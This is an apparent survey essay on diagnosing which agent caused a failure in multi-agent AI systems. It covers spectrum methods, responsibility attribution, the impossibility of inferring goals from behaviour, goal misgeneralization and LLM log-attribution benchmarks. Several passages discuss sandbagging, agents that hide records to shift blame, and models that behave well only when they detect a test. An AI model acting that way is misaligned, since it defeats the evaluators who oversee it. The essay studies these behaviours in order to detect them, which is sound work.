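- c₁: 2 / √((2 + 1)(2 + 1)) ≈ 0.67
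- c₂: 2 / √((2 + 1)(2 + 0)) ≈ 0.82
- c₃: 1 / √((1 + 2)(1 + 1)) ≈ 0.41

So c₂ ranks highest, but run 3 failed with only c₁ involved. If every failure comes from a component in the table, c₁ must be faulty, and c₂ may not be. The score is meant for single faults, and no single component can explain all three failures. Barinel, a method that Natan and colleagues build on, treats the participants in each failed run as a conflict. The conflicts here are {c₁, c₂}, {c₂, c₃} and {c₁}, and the minimal diagnoses are {c₁, c₂} and {c₁, c₃}. I would check these diagnoses before trusting the ranking, especially when several agents may be faulty.

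The table can't distinguish between agents if they all take part in every run. Suppose the sales report is wrong on three mornings out of ten. R, A, W and K all work every morning, so each has three failed runs and seven successful ones, and each scores 3 / √(3 × 10) ≈ 0.55. A different formula would also give them equal scores, because it would use the same counts.

The company could break the tie by varying the team. Suppose a spare retriever, R′, replaces R on five of the ten mornings, and all three failures occur on the other five. R's score rises to 3 / √(3 × 5) ≈ 0.77, R′ scores 0, and the others stay at 0.55. But if R always reads the ledger through D, and R′ always uses a different connection, D also scores 0.77. The company then can't tell from the table whether the agent or its environment failed. To find out, it would have to let R use the other connection, and R′ use D, on some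 mornings.

Passos, Abreu and Rossetti (2015), in *Spectrum-Based Fault Localisation for Multi-Agent Systems*, deal with constantly active agents in another way. They record whether each agent performed unexpectedly at each time step, rather than whether it took part, and discard the steps at which every agent or no agent performed unexpectedly. They tested 42 formulas on a simulation in which 25 agents collect gold, one of them with a planted fault. Ten formulas, including Ochiai, did best, with an average accuracy of 96%. This means that about one healthy agent ranked ahead of the faulty one; giving every agent the same score would result in 50% accuracy.

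The planted faults included agents that concealed where the gold was and agents that had lost part of a plan. The first resembles misalignment and the second incapacity, but the table records both as unexpected performance, so the ranking can at best identify the faulty agent, not why it failed. The test also contained few cascading faults, in which one agent's error makes another perform badly, and Passos and colleagues warn that these could reduce accuracy. Such faults are normal in the sales pipeline, where a wrong figure from R makes A's total wrong too, and the table may mark both agents every time. Researchers have since adapted spectrum methods to language-model agents, beginning with *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025).

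### When agents keep their plans private

In the work described so far, one investigator could see every agent's plan or record. When agents belong to different companies, their owners may refuse to share this information. *Privacy-aware Distributed Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Plans* (Natan and Kalech, 2022) presents algorithms that let agents identify the faulty ones among them without sharing plans. *Diagnosing Multi-Agent STRIPS Plans* (Natan, Stern and colleagues, 2024) describes a distributed algorithm that handles plans with private actions and finds the same diagnoses as a central investigator would. An improved version ran more than ten times as fast as the basic distributed algorithm.

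The four-run table shows how private diagnosis can work. In the version by Natan and colleagues, each component knows only about the runs in which it took part. It finds the smallest sets of suspects that explain the failures it knows about, combines them with the sets it has received, and passes the result on:

1. c₁ knows that runs 1 and 3 failed. The only minimal explanation is {c₁}, which it passes to c₂.
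2. c₂ knows that runs 1 and 2 failed, which {c₂} or {c₁, c₃} would explain. Combining these with {c₁} gives {c₁, c₂} and {c₁, c₃}.
3. c₃ knows that run 2 failed. Both sets already explain that failure, so they are the final diagnoses.

This gives the same diagnoses as before without any component sharing its full list of runs. In Son and colleagues' method, by contrast, each agent sees only its own actions and the facts they involve. When one of those facts differs from the plan's prediction, the agent asks its neighbours whether they can explain the discrepancy.

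Distributing the diagnosis among agents can require many messages. Kalech and Kaminka compared six ways of diagnosing disagreements on thousands of simulated failures, and found that having one agent decide between the competing explanations greatly reduced communication. But that agent has to learn what the others believe, which may conflict with privacy.

A more serious problem for our purposes is that the agents must be honest. Suppose c₁ hides run 3, in which it failed alone. The diagnoses become {c₂} and {c₁, c₃}, so only c₂ could explain the remaining failures by itself. A misaligned agent might hide a run to shift suspicion in this way, which a broken sensor would not do. As with the logs, it is safer if the agents do not keep the record themselves.

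### Sharing out responsibility

When several agents contributed to a failure, an investigator may want to know how much each one mattered. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study this in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for agents that each see only part of the situation. The processes named in the title are a standard mathematical model of such teams. Each agent in the model has an information state, containing everything it uses to choose its next action, and a policy, giving the probability of each action in each information state.

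Their definition of a cause starts from the counterfactual test. The investigator looks for a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome, with all chance events held fixed. An action in this set is part of the actual cause if the agent choosing it would have had the same information in the changed run as in the original. The other actions in the set form the contingency, because the agents choosing them would have been responding to a different situation.

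For example, an assassin poisons a victim's water, and would have poisoned it at the next opportunity if it had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing both the act of poisoning and the later decision to do nothing. Doing nothing would be an odd cause of death, and this definition treats it only as a contingency, because without the first poisoning the assassin would have found the water clean.

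Agent i's degree of responsibility is then a weighted average over all the causes, counting each combination of a cause with a contingency and a set of alternative actions:

responsibility of i = Σ b꜀ (m꜀ / k꜀) / Σ b꜀

For combination c, m꜀ is the number of i's actions in the cause. The denominator k꜀ is the total number of actions in the cause and contingency, excluding i's own actions in the contingency. The investigator chooses the weight b꜀. If none of i's actions belongs to a cause, i's responsibility is 0.

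The assassin has one action in the cause and one in the contingency, so m and k are both 1 and the responsibility is 1. An earlier definition by Chockler and Halpern gives 1/2 because it counts the assassin's own contingency action in the denominator. Under that definition, being ready to try again makes the assassin less responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave out the agent's own contingency actions to remove that advantage.

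In the sales pipeline, suppose R correctly saves 40 and 60, A totals them as 90, W copies that total into the report and K approves it. If R's file is held fixed, any of the other three could have prevented the wrong report with one different action: A by totalling correctly, W by writing 100, or K by rejecting the report. With equal weights, each has a responsibility of 1/3. Chockler and Halpern's definition uses an agent's largest value instead of an average, so each has a responsibility of 1. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1 under either definition.

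W's one-third share is hard to accept as blame, because W did its job and saw nothing to suggest that the total should be 100. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure of blame that depends on what an agent believes about the effects of its actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues use responsibility, which doesn't depend on those beliefs, so A's share is 1/3 whether it added badly or understated the total on purpose.

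Each agent's share of responsibility also depends on the weights. Triantafyllou and colleagues analysed a five-round card game that a team of two agents had tied, and found 19 combinations of causes, contingencies and alternative actions that would have turned the tie into a win. When they counted only distinct causes, one player bore most of the responsibility. As the weighting included more of the alternatives and contingencies, most of the responsibility shifted to the other player. Anyone who uses these shares to divide the cost of a failure should therefore choose the weights beforehand.

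Finding all the causes by exhaustive search is slow, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a sampling-based tree search to reduce the work. The 2022 paper also assumes knowledge of the agents' policies and of the chance events in the run, and this requirement is harder to meet. At best, an investigator can rerun a language-model agent to estimate what it would have done with different information.

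## 2018 to 2022: whether behaviour can separate goals from ability

Even complete knowledge of an agent's policy would not show whether it failed through misalignment or incapacity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in a very general setting in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, whose conference version appeared in 2018. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what people want by watching them. Because people make systematic mistakes, the system has to work out both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. An investigator who suspects R, the retriever in the invented sales pipeline, has to work out the same two things about R.

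### Many goals for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a goal and a way of pursuing it. The goal is a reward function G, which gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The way of pursuing it is a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy π, a rule that picks an action in each situation. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, G) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(G) = π.

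Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π is enough to prove this. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal if we can assume any planner.

A more instructive example reverses both parts. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats G as p would treat −G. Then

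(−p)(−G) = p(G)

If p perfectly maximises a goal, −p perfectly minimises it. An agent that perfectly minimises the opposite of a goal therefore behaves exactly like one that maximises the goal itself. Suppose the ledger's second figure is 60, and G rewards accuracy:

| What R saves | Value under G | Value under −G |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | −1 |
| A note that the figure is missing | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | −1 | 1 |

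An agent that maximises G saves 60, and so does an agent that has the opposite goal but always takes the worst option for it. If R saves 50 instead, it may be competently pursuing the goal of producing wrong figures, or its goal may be to produce right ones while it always takes the worst option for that goal. The first is misalignment, provided R correctly identified what the user intended, and the second is an extreme case of incapacity.

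Watching R in more situations does not help, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in all of them. Earlier work had found milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward does not change which actions are best, and if two goals lead to the same action in one environment, an observer can try to tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in others. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

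The choice between the two explanations matters when somebody changes the agent, even if both predict the same behaviour everywhere before the change. If R has been saving 60 only because its goal is to save wrong figures and it always picks the worst action for that goal, an upgrade that corrected its planning would make it start saving 50.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The perfect minimiser seems contrived, but we cannot tell a goal from its exact opposite by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. By this measure, a pair and its reversed version are almost equally simple, because reversing a pair takes only two minus signs.

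It may also favour explanations that are worse than either. For example, R might have no goal and a planner that returns π regardless, in which case it intends none of its wrong figures. Or R might have a reward function that gives 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that takes the action with the highest reward. R would then intend all of its wrong figures and never make a mistake.

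These explanations are short because applying p to G in any compatible pair already produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into one of the odd pairs. An odd pair therefore need be only a few lines longer than the shortest compatible pair. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since in one invented for the purpose the true explanation could have a one-character name. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that returns π runs about as fast as the policy itself.

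Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is considerably longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and separately for wine. It would also depend on judgements about what is rational, on which people disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. This argument may not apply to a retriever that only copies figures, since a sensible explanation of its behaviour could be quite short. The problem of the opposite goal still applies, because it does not depend on how complicated the agent is.

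### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no method can reliably infer an agent's goal from only its policy and a preference for simplicity. Inference may still be possible with further assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives.

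In the sales pipeline, an investigator could exclude some pairs by making any of three assumptions, each of which could be false. She might assume that R can read this table because it reads similar tables correctly in other tasks, but the layout of this one may be unusually confusing. She might assume that R knew the right figure because the trace shows a reply from D containing 60, but R may have overlooked the 60 if the reply was long. She might also assume that R wants accurate figures because its developers rewarded accuracy, but an agent can learn a goal other than the one its developers rewarded.

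Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he would.

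If Alice were a program, her code could show which explanation was correct. One version would call when an estimate based on the cards put her chance of winning above 50%, and the other would call when an estimate based on Bob's behaviour put it below 50%. But reading the code helps only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. This is hard to establish for a human brain, and also for a language model, whose internal activations have no labels.

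### False beliefs and failed plans

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already shown that more specific assumptions make it possible to infer an agent's values from its behaviour. Its model has separate parts for what the agent values, what it believes, how random its choices are and how steeply it discounts the future. The agent chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(α × EU(a)), where EU(a) is the action's expected utility given the agent's beliefs, and α measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Bayesian inference then estimates all four parts together from the agent's actions.

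In one of their examples, a person walks past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian cafe. The route suggests that the person wanted noodles if they believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much they like noodles if they knew it was closed. The model assigns a probability to each possibility, and an investigator would want to do the same with R's belief about the second figure.

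Evans and colleagues also tested their model on three walks, two ending at a donut shop and one at the cafe. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts. Their model, which allowed for people who plan to eat well but give in when a donut is close, assigned a 59% probability to a preference for the cafe. Of 50 human subjects, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of seven points, so an even split is also possible. The imaginary walker has no real preference to check against, so the experiment measures agreement with human judgement, not accuracy.

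*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) deals with people who fail because planning is hard. It models a person as an agent that searches for a plan for a limited time, carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. In a maze with locked doors, such an agent may use its only key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem and then find that it needs more keys. The method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, even though the agent never reaches it. Earlier methods that assumed goals were always achievable could not handle irreversible failures like this one.

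With three-quarters of each run visible, the method ranked the true goal first in 74% of maze runs, which had three possible goals, and in 87% of simulated computer intrusion runs, which had 20. Its judgements also correlated more closely with those of eight human observers than a standard method's did (0.89 against 0.51). On maze runs by real people, it was right 79% of the time. But on a word-building task, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the agents planned with a cruder rule of thumb than the method assumed.

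These methods avoid the problem of the perfect minimiser by assuming that the agent is trying to reach its goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also assume that the true goal is on a short list. If the list for R contains only "save accurate figures", their method will attribute every wrong figure to bad planning. If the list also contains "keep the total low", the attribution will depend on how likely each goal was beforehand and how poor a planner R might be.

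A follow-up, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), adds two kinds of error. An agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, or occasionally take an action it did not plan. If R confused gross sales with net sales, it would be making the first kind of error. It would competently pursue the wrong goal, but it would not be misaligned in the narrow sense, because it would believe it was doing what the user wanted.

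### Agents that kept their skills

Training gives researchers another source of evidence, since they know what they rewarded and can change the conditions afterwards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this with simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, final version 2022). In CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

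The agent clearly kept its skill after the change, but its goal could have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, so even this small agent did not have one consistent goal.

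Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell the two kinds of failure apart, and tried it on a small grid. The method compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some square with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed reactions without a goal. An agent that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a 7% probability.

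The test relies on a normative assumption, so it does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Its candidate goals all have the form "reach this square", which excludes any function that rewards the agent for whatever it does. That restriction is reasonable for a grid, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that plausible goals are generally hard to specify in advance. They add that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into the framework, which is a serious limitation for pipelines.

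*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that showed both kinds of failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than an agent that moved at random. This revealed that it had learned an unintended goal. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck and did nothing coherent, which revealed a limit of its ability.

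The paper also gives an example with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded with "What's 6?" and gave the right answer after the user replied. It could do the sum, but it had apparently picked up the goal of asking at least one question first.

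InstructGPT, which was trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. This failure is harder to classify. The model may have learned to be informative even when the information is harmful. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so it may have learned exactly what they rewarded. The answer alone cannot show whether it did, though records of how the raters scored similar answers might.

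None of these experiments shows misalignment in the narrow sense. The sphere-visiting agent received its penalties as an input, so it had the information to detect that something was wrong, but this does not show that it represented what its designers wanted. The experiments also do not show how common such failures are, because the researchers designed most of the examples to produce them. A larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), examines agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 new environments, to test whether an agent's behaviour can be predicted from its training.

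Even flawless feedback during training leaves some doubt about a system's goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that answers questions about the weather, including whether it is sunny, which its developers cannot observe. The system might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the developers would judge correct. If their judgements are always right during training, both strategies score perfectly. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. The theorem does not show that dishonest systems are likely.

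### Underperforming on purpose

The agents in these games did not try to hide their skills. An agent that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly at a task it can do, is harder to diagnose because its behaviour looks like incapacity.

Psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss, and one of their tests looks for people who choose the wrong answer more often than they would by guessing. Suppose R answers 50 questions, each asking which of two figures is in the ledger. If it cannot read the ledger, it should get about 25 right by guessing, and the chance of it getting 15 or fewer is only about 1 in 300. A score that low suggests that R knows the answers and is avoiding them. But the test will miss an R that knows the answers and picks at random, because it will score the same as one that is guessing.

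Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested the idea on three small language models, using ten-option questions in four subjects. When told to underperform, none of the models scored significantly below chance in any subject. One mostly chose options from the middle of the list, wherever the right answer was. When told to pick the least likely answer, two of the models scored as low as 2 or 3% in some subjects, so they could avoid right answers. A score at or above chance is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know the answers, although a score well below chance is good evidence of hidden knowledge.

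A more general approach is to model both explanations and compare how well they predict a series of scores. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) simulates an agent whose goal is to do dangerous things. The agent takes 50 tests of its ability to do them. If its total score reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise it is free to act for some time after the tests, so its best strategy is often to hold back during them. Dyer and colleagues use the likelihood ratio of the observed scores to compare this agent with an incapable one that always takes the least dangerous action.

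With a lenient limit, the ratio distinguished the two almost perfectly, because the capable agent had room to score some points and did so. With the strictest limit and 100 free steps to follow, the test was almost useless, because the capable agent also chose the safest action nearly every time. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping agents from learning how strict a test is or how much freedom will follow it. Their test also requires an exact model of each kind of agent, which nobody has for R.

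### Perfect imitation

If the imitation is perfect, no test of behaviour alone can work. Let b be any record that the investigator might obtain, and suppose that every b is equally probable whether R is unable or only pretending. Any rule for judging R accuses it with some probability d(b) when the record is b. Then

Σ d(b) P(b | pretending) = Σ d(b) P(b | unable)

because the two sums are identical term by term. A rule that catches 90% of pretenders also accuses 90% of agents that are honestly unable. As in the earlier probe calculations, every result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so more runs do not help if the imitation covers those too.

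Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a result of this kind for tests of language models. If an agent can detect some signal that it is being tested and is flexible enough to act on it, good behaviour in the test shows only that it is one of the agents that behave well in that test, and these agents may behave differently elsewhere. The theorem applies whether the agent is scheming or has merely become too used to the format of tests. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

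An agent that always feigns incapacity gets no benefit from its hidden ability. If R is pretending so that it can achieve something later, it will have to read a table correctly at some point when that serves its purpose. A record of that occasion would distinguish pretence from real incapacity, but R may wait until nobody is recording or until the harm is already done.

Partial imitation can defeat real investigators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), methods based on behaviour alone failed against models that researchers had trained to copy a weaker model's answers. A little training on the task restored the hidden performance, and by the standard of *Goal Misgeneralization*, a model that needs only quick tuning was already capable. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not hiding anything. So if R reads the table correctly after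 one demonstration, the investigator can conclude that R had the ability or could easily gain it, but not that R was holding it back.

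## 2025 and 2026: finding the responsible agent in a log

An investigator often has only the log of one failed run, with no logical model of the agents and no time for a series of tests. Since 2025, much of the research on failure attribution has addressed this situation by giving the log to a language model and asking it which agent caused the failure and at which step.

### The decisive error

Who&When, the benchmark that set this task in 2025, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Expert annotators labelled each run with one agent and one step, which they called the decisive error. The definition is counterfactual. Suppose that someone corrects the action at step i and lets the run continue from there. In the notation of *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Z(τ) = 1 means that run τ failed, and we can write τᵢ for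 the run that follows the correction. Step i is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τᵢ) = 0

When several steps satisfy this condition, the earliest one gets the label by convention, and the agent that acted at that step is the responsible agent.

In the invented sales pipeline, suppose the ledger shows 60 and R saved 50. Correcting R's file would have led to a correct report, so R is the responsible agent, whether it misread a column or made the number up. R may also get the label if the database connection D returned an out-of-date 50 and R copied it faithfully, because replacing the saved 50 with 60 would have fixed that report too. An annotator could object that R made no mistake to correct, but couldn't name the database instead, because under the definition every step is an agent's action.

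Who&When came with three simple methods:

- **All-at-once** gives a language model the whole log and asks for the agent and the step.
- **Step-by-step** reveals the log gradually and asks after each step whether the decisive error has occurred.
- **Binary search** asks which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again until one step is left.

All-at-once was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Step-by-step was best at naming the step, but with only 14.2%.

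Those figures are now out of date. *DeFA* (2026) reran the step-by-step method with three models on all 184 logs. It found the exact step in 22 to 27% of them and came within three steps in about 60%, which would often be close enough to show a developer where to start reading. Newer methods do better. In late May 2026, FALAT ranked first on Wizwand's *Trajectory Attribution on Who&When n=58 (Hand-Crafted)* (2026), a leaderboard for the logs from hand-built systems. It found the right agent in 73% of those logs and the exact step in 29%. Wizwand also ranked FALAT first on the 126 logs from automatically generated systems, with 68% for the agent and 46% for the step. Weighted by the number of logs, its averages are about 70% for the agent and 41% for the step.

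### Training on replayed and altered runs

Experts can label a few hundred logs, but training a model takes thousands. *AgenTracer* generates labels automatically, using counterfactual replay and fault injection. Counterfactual replay changes a step in a failed run and reruns the rest to see whether the outcome changes. Fault injection inserts an error programmatically, so its location is known in advance. The resulting eight-billion-parameter tracer takes a log and outputs the decisive step and an explanation. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), its training used about 2,500 failed runs. On Who&When, the tracer beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18%.

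*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) objects that replay can give unstable answers, since changing one step also changes the later prompts, the tool results and how the agents coordinate. This is a fair criticism, but I think it applies to the whole task, because a decisive error is defined by the result of such a rerun. If correcting a step leads to success in six reruns out of ten, the definition leaves it unclear whether the step was decisive. A method that only reads the log has the same problem but doesn't reveal it.

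*Who&When Pro*, a much larger 2026 benchmark, avoids some of this uncertainty by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, injecting an error there and letting the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only the runs that fail as a result. It contains 12,326 such runs from 15 agent frameworks, each labelled with the agent, the step and one of 18 kinds of error.

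These labels are more reliable than an annotator's opinion, because the run succeeded without the injected error. But every failure in the benchmark starts from one deliberate change, whereas real failures may have several causes. Injected errors can also leave clues that real ones would not. Before testing BLADE on this benchmark, Guo and colleagues removed metadata that revealed where the errors were.

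Spectrum analysis needs no labels. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* applies it to language-model agents by running the failed task repeatedly and looking for actions that are more common when the task fails. This suits failures that occur in only some runs. If D always returns the stale figure, every run fails, and the company would first need to vary the pipeline, as in the example with the spare retriever.

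### Second opinions and causal graphs

A single reading of a long log is easy to get wrong, so Xia and colleagues add a review stage. Their system, AgentLocate, works in three steps:

1. A language model, the judge, names an agent and a step.
2. Several evaluators, which are models with differently worded prompts, reread the log with the judge's answer in front of them. Each gives its own answer, its reasons and a confidence between 0 and 1. The answer with the highest total confidence wins.
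3. The judge is fine-tuned on the evaluators' answers and reasons from a separate set of failures, and the tuned judge then gives the final answers for new logs.

The vote weights each evaluator's choice by its stated confidence. If two evaluators name R with confidences of 0.5 and 0.3 and a third names K with 0.9, K wins by 0.9 to 0.8. All the evaluators have seen the judge's answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent evaluators. Xia and colleagues report that neither the first judge nor the vote is accurate enough by itself. The tuned judge did better than earlier methods on Who&When and on a second benchmark, Aegis-Bench. The reasons seem to have given the tuned judge information that the vote alone did not capture.

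AgentLocate still returns one agent and one step. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a causal error graph, which can include several errors and the links between them. The paper distinguishes anomalies (odd behaviour that did not contribute to the failure), errors (deviations that did) and failures (bad final outcomes). If R queries D twice for no reason, then invents a 50, the repeated query is an anomaly, the invented 50 is an error and the wrong report is the failure.

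The diagnostic agent first divides the log into events and identifies the failure. It then proposes errors, ties each to an event, and links errors that caused or amplified others. A checker rejects any error that has no path to the failure. Finally, the agent rates how likely fixing each error alone would have been to prevent the failure or greatly reduce it. This would be useful for a run in which A added wrongly and K approved the result, because both errors would appear, each with its own rating.

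Yang and colleagues built a test set from 150 failed runs by the model GLM-4.6 on web research, customer service and coding tasks. Coding agents drafted and criticised a graph for each run, and they kept only the 100 graphs on which the last two reviewers agreed. The new method scored on average 9.0 points higher against these graphs than strong agents such as Claude Code and Codex under lenient marking, and 4.9 points higher under strict marking. However, the 50 discarded runs were probably among the hardest to diagnose, and because Claude Code and Codex made the reference graphs, a high score partly measures agreement with other language models. Graphs that human experts made for the same 100 runs matched the automatic ones fairly well, with an overall similarity of 71.5.

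### Using the shape of the team

The way agents communicate may also indicate what went wrong. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four structures. In a layered team, such as the sales pipeline, work passes down a chain. In a centralised team, a hub agent directs the others. Decentralised agents talk directly to their peers, and agents with a shared message pool all post to it and read from it. In 851 annotated runs, different structures were associated with different failures. Layered teams tended to lose information along the chain, while in centralised teams the hub tended to have trouble with the final check.

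The tool MAScope first works out the pipeline's structure from the log. It shortens the log, uses a language model to list which agents directed, used or commented on other agents' work, and checks each relation against the passage cited for it. In the second stage, another model diagnoses the failure. It receives the log, the structure, a description of how pipelines with that structure typically fail, and how often each kind of failure occurred in earlier runs with it. A company can reuse the first stage's result for as long as the pipeline's design stays the same.

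MAScope assigns failure types from a list of 14, so Liu and colleagues measure it by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false labels and gives rare types the same weight as common ones. Adding the correct structure and its failure patterns raised a small model's score from 0.173 to 0.350 and a larger model's from 0.372 to 0.399. When MAScope inferred the structure itself, the small model still scored 0.346.

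I doubt that the structure explains all of this gain. Only three software frameworks produced the 851 runs, and each used one structure. The frequencies supplied to the small model may therefore reflect how ChatDev or MetaGPT usually fails, rather than how chains or message pools usually fail. On a separate collection with injected faults and a wider range of designs, the model's score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321. This may not matter much to a company that always runs the same pipeline, because its past failures are a reasonable guide to the next one. But those past failures, like the failure rates in de Kleer and Williams's program, describe what is common and contain no evidence about the particular run being diagnosed.

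### When no single step is decisive

Searching for one decisive step works well if there was one mistake and nobody could have repaired it later. Otherwise the definition of a decisive step can give an odd answer or none.

In the run where A adds wrongly and K approves the result, both steps are decisive. The convention selects A because A acted first, so the label omits K's failure, even though a working K would also catch future mistakes by W.

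Now suppose that R saves 50 instead of 60, and W drops the last digit of the total it receives. The report gives 9. Correcting only R changes this to 10, and correcting only W changes it to 90. No single correction produces 100, so this run has no decisive error. Describing the failure requires a set of repairs, like those Li and colleagues recover by replaying corrected messages.

Later agents may also be able to correct a mistake. One of the eight developers of multi-agent systems interviewed for *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) warned against judging an agent's behaviour in isolation, because later actions might compensate for a failed one. Researchers also describe what they are looking for in two ways, which can lead to different answers. Who&When looks for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, while *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey,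 looks for the point at which the failure became inevitable. Suppose that A is supposed to recheck R's figures against the ledger but skips the check. Who&When's description selects R, whose mistake is the earliest decisive error. The survey's description selects A, because the failure was still avoidable until A skipped the check.

People disagree about these cases too. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step that helped to cause the failure in 289 runs, which took about 346 hours of work. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16%, two marked 28%, and one marked 56%. One reason is that experts have different ideas of how the agents should have solved the task. If one expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, they will see the first mistake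 in different places.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by treating reasonable answers as wrong. They ran each model three times on every log, ranked the steps by how often the model chose them, and compared that ranking with the experts' ranking. On runs from a hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. On runs from automatically generated systems, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies worked slightly better than asking one model repeatedly.

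These results show that models do much better than chance at finding steps that experts consider faulty, but not that they can find a decisive error, which is a narrower task. Different perspectives don't explain all of the disagreement among the experts, who could mark as many steps as they liked. A strict expert and a lenient one would therefore differ even if they agreed on what had happened. The practical lesson for an investigator is to ask for several candidate steps with reasons, and to treat a step that only one reader picks as a lead.

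### Who and when, but not why

A correct label, like Reiter's method, doesn't establish the agent's motive. "R, at the step where it saved the file" applies whether R misread a column or invented a figure. Some benchmarks also label the type of error, so it is worth checking whether any of their types would separate misalignment, incapacity and environment failure.

The best-known list is MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues with 14 failure modes based on more than 1,600 runs. Its "inter-agent misalignment" category is about coordination, but some of the modes in it come closer to misalignment in the narrow sense. One is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. If R writes that the second figure is unavailable and then saves 50, the trace contains evidence that R knew what it was doing. But an agent that intends to copy the third column and accidentally copies the fourth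 would get the same label. Another mode is withholding information from a colleague, which an agent may do to deceive or because it does not realise that anyone needs the information. The modes are easier to apply because they describe what an observer can see in the log, but none of them requires the annotator to decide what the agent knew.

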